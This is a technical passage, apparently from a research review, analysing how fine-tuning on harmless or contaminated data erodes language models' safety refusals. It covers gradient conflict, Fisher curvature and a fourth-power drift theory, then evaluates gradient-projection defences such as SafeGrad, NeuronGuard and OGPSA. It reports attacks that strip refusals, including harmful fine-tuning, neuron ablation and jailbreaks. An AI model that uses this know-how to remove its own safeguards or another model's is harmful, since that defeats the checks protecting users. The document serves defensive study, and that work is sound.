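"Low conflict" is also relative here. Guo and colleagues chose examples with less conflict than the rest of Alpaca, but not necessarily none, and they don't report the inner products. They also chose the examples before training, and the gradients could have changed direction over the about 25 updates in each run.

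That second point limits what any test of this kind can exclude. When a model follows the task gradient in very small steps, its safety loss can rise only while the inner product of the two gradients is negative. So if the safety loss ends higher than it began, the gradients must have conflicted at some point. Real training differs in taking larger steps and using optimisers such as Adam, and the ASR is not itself a loss. The experiment is still evidence against conflict at the start of training as the main cause, but it can't exclude conflict that develops later.

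The loss of refusals is well supported. It also occurred in Qwen 2.5 7B, with a second harmless dataset called Dolly, and in a version of Llama trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation. On another benchmark, StrongReject, the version of Llama with the most safety training resisted 90% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards, close to the released model's 45%. But Guo and colleagues published the comparison between low-conflict and random examples only for Llama.

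### How much the training method matters

Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmless examples had effects beyond removing its refusals. The table shows the released models' ASR and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Llama ASR | Llama MMLU | Qwen ASR | Qwen MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
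| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely better than guessing on MMLU. A developer would discard that model regardless of its safety. Even the 100-example run lowered Llama's score by nearly 14 points, so the low-conflict test used settings that also damaged general knowledge. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because it lost most of its refusals but less than five points on MMLU.

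Fine-tuning on 100 examples with LoRA, which trains only two thin matrices beside each frozen one, did not weaken the released models' refusals. It did weaken refusals in the two Llama versions with extra safety training, which reached 24.5% and 11.0%. LoRA changes both how far the weights can move and in which directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the intensity of training, but it does show that the examples alone don't determine the result.

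Other experiments on harmless data found smaller losses of safety. In *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuning the same released Llama model to write database queries raised its ASR on HEx-PHI from 1.5% to 18.5%, and fine-tuning it to summarise conversations raised the ASR to 30.9%.

Varying the training settings directly gives clearer evidence. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of batches averaged before each update, training for longer where learning was slower. The best settings cut the ASR from 16.0% to 4.6%, with similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered the ASR to about 3%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca led to an ASR of 18.5%, while fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from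 ORCA, another harmless dataset, led to 0.2% and a slightly better MT-Bench score. The study measured these rates by searching replies for refusal phrases, which is cruder than having a model judge them.

A lower learning rate does not change the angle between two gradients. To first order, the rise in safety loss for each unit of progress on the task is

$$\frac{-\langle g_{\text{safe}},\, g_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2}$$

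The angle between the two gradients does not depend on the learning rate. If gentler training reaches the same usefulness and keeps more refusals, then some of the damage must come from effects the angle doesn't measure, such as steps that overshoot or noise from small batches. This inference is only moderately strong, because two models with equal MT-Bench scores can have different task losses.

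The size of the gradients seems to matter as well as the angle between them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples with large gradients damaged safety more than examples with moderate ones, and also moved the model's outputs back towards those of the original pretrained model. This supports one of several rival explanations listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Another is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a small disturbance there can undo it.

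### The Fisher matrix and the last layer

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disturbs the final stage of computation, which turns this recognition into a refusal. They call this stage routing, and their first evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix.

The Fisher matrix $F$ gives, for each direction in weight space, how strongly a small step changes the model's outputs. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

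$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\Delta$ is zero. $F$ is therefore the curvature of the divergence at that minimum. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures its curvature. Along a sharp direction, with a large eigenvalue, even a short step changes the outputs noticeably. Along a flat one, the model can move much further before anything happens. The matrix is also an average over gradients:

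$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[s\,s^{\top}\right], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the model itself generates the output $y$ for each prompt $x$.

For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues estimated one Fisher matrix from 100 harmful prompts with refusals and another from 100 science questions with correct answers. Before extra safety training, the top direction accounted for an average of 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27.1% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. Refusals therefore depend on fewer directions than science answers do, which fits the earlier finding that safety gradients are low-rank. The similar wording of refusals may partly explain both results.

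Extra safety training made the refusal curvature about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it 11.2-fold in the final layer's feed-forward output matrix. The science curvature in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues interpret the local increase in refusal curvature as damage to the routing.

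However, they used written refusals for $y$ instead of the model's own outputs, so they estimated the empirical Fisher rather than the matrix defined above. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature, and that its accuracy depends on how closely the model's predictions match the data.

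The difference can be large even in a model whose only weight is the log-odds of refusing. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the true Fisher value is $p(1-p)$, but the empirical value, computed with a refusal as the target, is $(1-p)^2$. When $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the true value roughly triples, while the empirical value rises 11-fold.

The 11.2-fold rise may therefore partly reflect that refusals had become less likely. The hundred-fold flattening has a similar problem. The 100 test prompts came from the safety training set, and a model that has just learned those refusals will have small gradients on them. But a poorer fit alone would not obviously explain why the curvature rose in the final layer and fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

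For more direct evidence, Guo and colleagues looked at the model's internal state just as it starts its answer. They converted the state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, then compared the scores for refusal words with those for words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

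They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favour of refusal. This result was largely guaranteed, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it carries over almost everything the earlier layers contributed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a fault in the final layer from one that began in an earlier layer.

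### How easily refusals come back

The quick recovery of refusals is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* reports similar repairs with a single example. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model from scratch to recognise hundreds of different harmful requests.

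Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" also helped, with no change to the weights. It cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. But a model could continue an apology with a refusal even if it hadn't detected that the request was harmful. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. Its checks after the ten- and 50-example repairs cover multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but not refusals of harmless requests. Most scores held up, except on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the fully fine-tuned versions with the most safety training lost 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen.

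Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety largely in place. They measured a model's loss on each text in a set before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, then correlated the two sets of losses. On harmful texts the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.995 across three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On other kinds of text it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. They also mapped the loss around Llama's weights along two directions and found that the curvature pattern changed by 1.5% for harmful content and 20% for general instructions.

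This need not contradict an 11-fold sharpening, because both measures are correlations, which ignore changes that apply equally everywhere. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the correlation between the losses would be exactly 1, and the model could still have stopped refusing. Likewise, multiplying all the curvature by 11 would leave the curvature score at zero. The results suggest that the model still ranks harmful texts in much the same way, which is compatible with a large change in whether it refuses.

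### How curvature can turn the task gradient

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how safety could fail without any conflict at the start. The gradient changes as the weights move, so a training path is not a random straight line. If it were, fine-tuning should be almost harmless. If safety depends on only $d$ of a model's $n$ directions, a random step has on average only $d/n$ of its squared length in them, or about 0.00003% with 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights.

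The theory assumes that the model starts at an exact optimum for safety. The safety gradient is therefore zero there, and the safety loss rises only through the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ sharpest directions of $F$, $g$ the task gradient at the start, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The Alignment Instability Condition then has three parts:

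1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ sharpest directions each have an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, and the eigenvalues of all the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient hardly touches the sensitive directions: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The task gradient turns towards them as training proceeds: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$.

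The product $Hg$ appears because moving the weights against $g$ changes the gradient at the rate $-Hg$. The factor $F^{1/2}$ makes turns into sharper directions count more.

The first theorem gives the cost of movement in the sensitive directions:

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\|^2 - O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

The second gives the amount of movement. If $t$ is training time, roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the path from the starting weights is

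$$\Delta(t) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, by condition 2. The second does, by condition 3, so $\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\|$ grows at least as fast as $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, minus small corrections. Putting this into the first theorem gives the fourth-power law:

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{8}\,\gamma^2 t^4$$

The paper states the law with an additional factor of $\lambda$, but its definition of $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.

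If the task gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start, the weights move along those directions in proportion to $t$, and the safety loss grows as $t^2$. Drift caused by curvature is slower at first but later catches up.

### The law in a model with two weights

This can happen in a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$. Let the task loss be $-x + xy$ and the safety loss be $50y^2$, with both weights starting at zero. The task gradient is $(y-1,\ x)$, which is $(-1, 0)$ at the start, so the first step changes only $x$ and leaves the safety loss unchanged.

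After that step $x$ is positive, so the second entry of the gradient is positive too, and gradient descent begins to push $y$ down. With very small steps,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x$$

Early on, $x \approx t$. Then $dy/dt \approx -t$, which gives $y \approx -t^2/2$. The safety loss is

$$50y^2 \approx 50 \cdot \frac{t^4}{4} = 12.5\,t^4$$

Doubling $t$ therefore multiplies it by 16. The general formula gives the same result, because $\gamma$ is 10 here and $\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 10^2 = 12.5$. The equations also have an exact solution, $x = \sinh t$ and $y = 1 - \cosh t$, which gives the values in the table.

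| $t$ | $y$ | Task loss | Safety loss | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.10 | 0.0013 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | −0.21 | 0.020 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | −0.081 | −0.44 | 0.33 | −0.36 |

Each doubling of training time roughly doubles the progress on the task but increases the damage to safety about 16-fold. Someone who stopped at $t = 0.1$ would see almost no damage and might expect four times as much training to be fine.

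The last column shows how gradient conflict develops. At the start the safety gradient is zero, so there is nothing to conflict with. As soon as $y$ moves, a conflict appears and strengthens. Curvature is therefore one way conflict arises during training, rather than an alternative to conflict. Checking the angle only once, before training, misses this conflict because it has not yet appeared. Removing the $y$ component from every step, as some projection defences would, keeps the safety loss in this example at zero.

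The example can also imitate the low-conflict experiment. Adding a term $0.05y$ to the task loss makes the gradient push slightly towards lower $y$ from the start. Then $y \approx -0.05t - t^2/2$, and at $t = 0.4$ the safety loss is about 0.50 instead of 0.32. Choosing a task without the extra term would prevent about a third of the damage and leave the rest, much like the better results for low-conflict examples in Llama.

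### Limits of the theory

In their abstract, Springer and colleagues describe the fragility of alignment as an intrinsic property of gradient descent on curved surfaces, but their theorems support a narrower claim. The theorems give a lower bound that holds for a short, unspecified time after fine-tuning starts, and only if the model starts at an exact safety optimum and moves in infinitely small steps, and the coupling $\gamma$ is large enough.

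The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The first theorem has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to $t$. The proof therefore subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a gain of order $t^4$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound may be negative and establish nothing.

The two-weight model avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. With a different safety loss, the law can fail. Replace $50y^2$ with

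$$50\left(y + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)^2$$

This safety loss has the same curvature at the starting point as before, so all three conditions still hold with the same $\gamma$. But its valley floor now curves along $y = -x^2/2$, almost exactly the path that training takes. The safety loss therefore grows only as about $0.8t^8$, and at $t = 0.4$ it is 0.0005 instead of 0.33. The sensitive direction rotates as the weights move, and the rotation cancels the drift. An appendix to the paper covers rotation but requires the coupling to outweigh it, and here it doesn't. Whether the valleys of real language models curve with the training path or away from it is an empirical question.

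Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory. They used Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. The matrix's eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first condition requires, but an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this drop was guaranteed. They did not calculate the coupling term, which they say would take too much computation, or check whether safety loss grows as the fourth power of training time.

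What they did calculate was an overlap score, which measures how much of a finished weight update lies in the sharp directions of the Fisher matrix:

$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the compressed update. This tests the first theorem, that movement in those directions is costly, but not the claim that curvature causes the movement. It also requires the update, so someone has to fine-tune the model before calculating it.

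A judge model scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the averages for some of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
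| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues found that the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The score failed for one set of 100 Alpaca examples, which raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 although its overlap was not clearly higher. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness well in either model. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix misses, or that its restricted updates strengthen the coupling.

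Training on harmless mathematics problems raised Qwen3's harmfulness score nearly as much as training on bad medical advice, although the paper groups the mathematics problems with the low-overlap datasets. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA training on mathematics or summaries left Llama's scores slightly below the starting value. Harmless fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to erode safety, at least over a short run.

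### Where experiment and theory agree

The two papers agree that a favourable angle at the start of fine-tuning does not guarantee safety, and both find that safety is most sensitive to a small number of directions. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on low-conflict data greatly reduced refusals. Springer and colleagues describe a mechanism that could cause this, but nobody has shown that it did so in Guo and colleagues' runs. The 25 updates in those runs were far from infinitely small, and a general overshoot that also damaged the model's knowledge would explain the results equally well.

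The papers disagree about curvature. In the theory, safety is fragile because the loss curves sharply along the few directions safety depends on. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made those directions about a hundred times flatter, and the model still lost its refusals. Under the theory, that flattening should reduce the damage from the same drift about a hundredfold. The disagreement may come from measuring curvature with the empirical Fisher, which shrinks when a model fits its refusals well. Repeating the measurement with outputs sampled from the model would show whether it does.

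Neither conflict at the start nor drift caused by curvature easily explains the learning-rate results. Both cause damage even when the steps are infinitely small, so gentler training to the same point should not remove it, but in Kim, Kwak and colleagues' experiments gentler training removed most of the damage. To separate the causes, a researcher could record the inner product between the safety gradient and the optimiser's actual update at every step of a run. If the sum of these products accounts for the rise in safety loss, then conflict that developed during training did the damage. If the sum falls well short, the steps were too large for the gradients to predict their effect on safety loss.

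## Experiments that remove the conflicting part of the gradient

*When Safety Routing Breaks* found that choosing low-conflict examples before fine-tuning reduces the loss of refusals but doesn't prevent it. The experiment couldn't rule out conflict that develops later in training. Gradient surgery can handle such conflict because it compares the gradients at every step and removes the part of one that opposes the other.

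Removing the conflicting part of the gradient, known as gradient surgery, is an experiment as well as a defence. If a model trained without that part ends up both safe and useful, the part was unnecessary for either goal, and the two goals were separable to that extent. If the model learns the task less well, the removed part was helping it learn. If safety still erodes, the damage has another source. These inferences hold only if the removal caused the result, and most published experiments changed something else at the same time.

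### SafeGrad: correcting the task gradient

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for a company that fine-tunes its own model on a customer's data. Each step uses a task gradient, $g_t$, from a batch of customer data and a safety gradient, $g_s$, from a batch of harmful prompts. If their inner product is negative, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's correction to the task gradient, subtracting its projection onto the safety gradient to give $g_t'$. Otherwise $g_t'$ equals $g_t$. The update then follows $g_t' + \rho\, g_s$, with $\rho = 1$ by default. Unlike PCGrad, SafeGrad never corrects the safety gradient.

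For the task gradient (3, 0) and safety gradient (−0.6, 0.8) from the two-weight map, the combined gradient is (1.32, 2.24). With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the task loss by 0.040 and the safety loss by 0.010, whereas a step along the plain sum of the two gradients raises the safety loss by 0.008. Although SafeGrad's step can raise the task loss, to first order it can never raise the safety loss on the current batch, because $g_t'$ is orthogonal to $g_s$ and the rest of the update is the safety gradient itself.

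The safety loss is the KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on harmful prompts close to the original model's. It compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while a loss on written refusals rewards only the tokens of one refusal. With the KL penalty, each prompt therefore carries more information about the original model's behaviour. With only 10 safety examples, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with written refusals.

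In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples. Most were film-review sentences from the SST2 dataset, labelled positive or negative, and the rest were harmful questions with compliant answers. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, SafeGrad, and SafeInstr, a simpler defence that mixes safety examples into the customer's data.

| Harmful share | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, SafeInstr | Harmful score, SafeGrad | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
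|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 93.9% |

SafeGrad's harmful score barely changed as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data grew fivefold, and it got at most eight fewer of the 872 test sentences right. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, with average harmful scores of 2.9% and 5.8%. A model can evidently learn this task from contaminated data and keep nearly all its refusals.

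Sorting film reviews is easy, so it is a weak test of whether safety interferes with learning. On school mathematics, which is harder, SafeGrad averaged 66.2% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing part of the task gradient can only slow first-order progress on the task, so the projection doesn't obviously explain this gain. The pull towards the original model may have limited overfitting, as gradient surgery seemed to do in some of the older multi-task experiments.

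### How much of SafeGrad's effect comes from the projection?

At a harmful share of 25%, the average cosine between the task and safety gradients was −0.05. Removing a component of that size takes away only 0.25% of the task gradient's squared length. A correction this small fits the small loss of accuracy, but it is unclear whether it could have cut the harmful score from 53.8% to 4.2%.

The KL loss could also explain SafeGrad's results. It adds a safety gradient at every step that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on harmful prompts, so SafeGrad repairs damage as well as preventing it. Running the KL loss without the projection would have separated the two effects, but Yi and colleagues didn't do this.

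The closest comparison is at a harmful share of 20%, where the harmful score was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with written refusals, and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. The two SafeGrad runs differ only in the safety loss, so switching to the KL loss cut the score by more than half. SafeInstr and SafeGrad with written refusals differ in the weight of the safety loss as well as in the projection. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples, which gives the safety loss about a tenth of the task's weight, while SafeGrad gives the two equal weight.

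The weight matters because each corrected step, like PCGrad's, is a weighted sum of the original gradients:

$$g_t' + \rho\, g_s = g_t + \left(\rho - \frac{\langle g_t, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\right) g_s$$

In the two-weight example, the bracket equals 2.8, so multiplying the safety loss by 2.8 gives the same step without projection. SafeGrad in effect raises the safety weight whenever the gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, which lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%, but they used the projection in every run. Repeating the sweep without the projection would show whether the automatic adjustment works better than a well-chosen fixed weight.

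They also plotted the cosine after each correction, but the formula guarantees that it is exactly zero, so the plot isn't evidence that safety and the task separated in practice. The AdamW optimiser then rescaled the corrected gradient, so the weight updates could still have opposed safety. Staying orthogonal to one direction doesn't always protect safety either. Yang and colleagues found that movement orthogonal to their alignment direction could quickly make a model unsafe.

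### Correcting a gradient chosen at random

*NeuronGuard* also uses gradient surgery during fine-tuning, but it chooses at random which gradient to correct. It is meant to protect a model against jailbreaks and attackers who switch off the neurons its refusals depend on. Every 200 steps, it fits a simple classifier to each layer and marks the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate a harmful prompt. The safety loss trains the model to refuse both with all its neurons working and with the marked neurons switched off, and to give similar outputs in both conditions.

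When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on film reviews, the task and safety gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps. The paper plots the cosine over time but doesn't give a percentage. Yi and colleagues had found an average cosine of 0.02 on harmless data. The different safety losses could explain some of the difference, because NeuronGuard teaches the model the new skill of refusing without its usual neurons, whereas SafeGrad only preserves what the model already does.

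When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random to project and adds the other unchanged. The paper argues that choosing at random avoids favouring either goal, and that projecting only one gradient avoids shrinking the update too much. But the rule protects only the loss whose gradient stays unchanged. In the two-weight example, projecting the safety gradient gives (0, 0.8) and a combined gradient of (3, 0.8). This step lowers the task loss by 0.090 but raises the safety loss by 0.012, which is worse for safety than the plain sum. Projecting the task gradient instead gives the same step as SafeGrad and lowers the safety loss by 0.010. If both choices are equally likely, the safety loss rises by about 0.001 on average, whereas PCGrad lowered it by 0.006.

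The trained models nevertheless did well on the paper's tests. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the neuron attack succeeded against Llama 89% of the time without a defence and 4% with NeuronGuard. Success rates for five kinds of jailbreak fell to 1% or less. NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on the reviews from 93% to 92%. It lowered accuracy in mathematics more, from 65% to 62% in Llama and from 65% to 58% in Qwen.

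NeuronGuard tested its method without the projection and with both gradients projected, and reports that removing any component raised the attack success rate or lowered accuracy. SafeGrad lacks a control without the projection, although NeuronGuard's version of that control weighted the two losses equally, which may have balanced them poorly. Other parts of the method clearly matter too, since marking the neurons only once, before training, raised the neuron attack's success rate from 4% to 29%.

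A related approach acts before the customer's fine-tuning, disturbing the model during safety training to make its refusals sturdier. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes one such method, Vaccine, which shifts the outputs of the attention modules in the direction that raises the safety loss fastest, then trains the model to stay safe despite the shift. In *OASIS*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that such disturbances often conflict with harmful gradients in a way that helps the model pick up harmful features. They make the disturbance orthogonal to the harmful gradient and concentrate training on the layers that matter most for safety. Harmful scores fell by about 60% compared with competing methods, and task performance stayed stable. This is only indirect evidence about separability, because OASIS projects an artificial disturbance instead of the task gradient. The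 60% also includes the effect of choosing layers.

### OGPSA: protecting ability during safety training

The same approach can protect general ability while a developer makes a model safer. Sun and colleagues call their version Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). It works as follows:

1. Take a small reference dataset for each ability to protect. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
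2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each dataset.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular arrows of length 1, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, with the Gram–Schmidt process. It takes the gradients in turn, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier arrows, and rescales what is left. If almost nothing is left, it drops that gradient.
4. At each training step, remove from the safety gradient every component along these arrows:

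$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \sum_j \langle g_s, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

5. Recompute the arrows every 30 steps in ordinary fine-tuning, or every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Suppose a model has three weights, the reference gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−1, 2, 2). Gram–Schmidt turns the reference gradients into the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing the safety gradient's components along both directions leaves (0, 0, 2), so a small step changes neither reference loss. The gradient's squared length falls from 9 to 4, so the step makes 44% of the original first-order progress on safety.

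This rule removes more of the safety gradient than it needs to. The safety gradient conflicted with the first reference gradient but agreed with the second, and OGPSA removed both components. Removing only the conflicting component would have left (0, 2, 2), which keeps 89% of the safety progress and also improves the second ability. Sun and colleagues prove that their direction lowers the safety loss fastest among steps of equal length that leave every reference loss unchanged. A developer who only wants to avoid making those losses worse can also choose directions that lower them.

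Sun and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples, first with fine-tuning on refusals and then with DPO. The table gives scores on some of their tests, where higher is better. WildChat measures how often the model refuses toxic prompts from real conversations, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text.

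| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary safety training | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary safety training | Llama, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
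| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

The clearest result is on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Ordinary safety training cut Qwen's score from 64.33% to 51.94%, and OGPSA brought it back to 63.96% with little change in safety, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable. Llama recovered about 60% of its IFEval loss with OGPSA, but it refused noticeably fewer toxic prompts than after ordinary safety training. Other abilities recovered less well. OGPSA recovered about half of Qwen's loss on AdvGLUE, and Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was lower with OGPSA than without it.

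The paper's main measure is the average percentage change over ten tests, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% in Qwen. SimpleQA contributes about 7.5 points of that 8.8-point increase. Its score rose only from 0.53% to 3.03%, but this is a large relative change because the original score was so low. Sun and colleagues advise readers not to rely on the average alone, and the IFEval result is better evidence.

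### What the reference gradients protect

OGPSA's guarantee covers only the reference losses. A step orthogonal to the gradient for truthful answers can still damage the model's programming ability or general knowledge. When Sun and colleagues used one reference dataset at a time in DPO, the truthfulness data restored Qwen's SimpleQA score to 3.2%, while the helpfulness data left it at 1.9%. This result fits their advice to choose reference data that match the abilities a developer wants to keep.

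Other results fit that advice less well. In ordinary fine-tuning, the truthfulness data raised Qwen's IFEval score from 57.3% to 62.9%, but the helpfulness data, which should be more relevant to following instructions, raised it only to 58.0%. Replacing both datasets with school mathematics problems still raised IFEval to 60.6%. It also raised SimpleQA from 0.8% to 3.4%, although the problems contain none of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

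One possible explanation is that all these reference examples reward answering the question. The safety examples reward refusal, so the projection may mainly stop the model from becoming less willing to answer in general. Chen and colleagues' finding that safety gradients can also promote mistaken refusals makes this plausible. Testing it would require harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest is the benchmark in Sun and colleagues' set that contains such requests, but they used only its unsafe half.

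The guarantee also holds only to first order, so the reference losses can still rise because of curvature or because the gradients change direction as the weights move. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of changing gradients by computing the projection directions once and never updating them. In ordinary fine-tuning, the IFEval score was 58.0% with these fixed directions, 57.3% without any projection, and 63.0% when the directions were updated every 30 steps. The relevant directions evidently change during training, and a projection based on old ones loses most of its benefit.

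More frequent updates didn't always help, although they should make the projection more accurate and so protect ability better. In DPO, updating every 2 steps instead of every 5 lowered IFEval from 63.4% to 59.9% and raised StrongReject from 72.6% to 80.6%. Some of this may be noise, because the paper has no error bars and changing only the number of reference examples moved IFEval between 61.2% and 64.3%. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the 12-point recovery after the full training sequence is much larger than that variation.

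DPO with OGPSA also made Qwen safer than DPO alone did, with a StrongReject score of 72.6% rather than 63.6%. To first order, removing part of a safety gradient can only slow the fall in safety loss, so either the projection affected training in some other way or the safety loss is a poor guide to the test score.

### NSPO: changing directions that ordinary text doesn't use

In their paper for ICLR 2026, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect the model's general abilities using each layer's inputs instead of its loss gradients. Their method, NSPO, works like GuardSpace in reverse, replacing harmful prompts with 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code. For each weight matrix, NSPO builds a projector $P$ onto the input directions that the examples don't use. It then replaces each safety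 gradient $G$ with $GP$, so the matrix's outputs on those examples don't change.

In principle this guarantee is stronger than OGPSA's, because it doesn't require small steps. If the projection covers every trained matrix, the model's outputs on the reference text stay the same however far the weights move. The guarantee is approximate in practice, because almost no direction is completely unused. Niu and colleagues therefore keep directions whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the examples use them, is below 0.0005. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, can also move the update back into directions that ordinary text uses.

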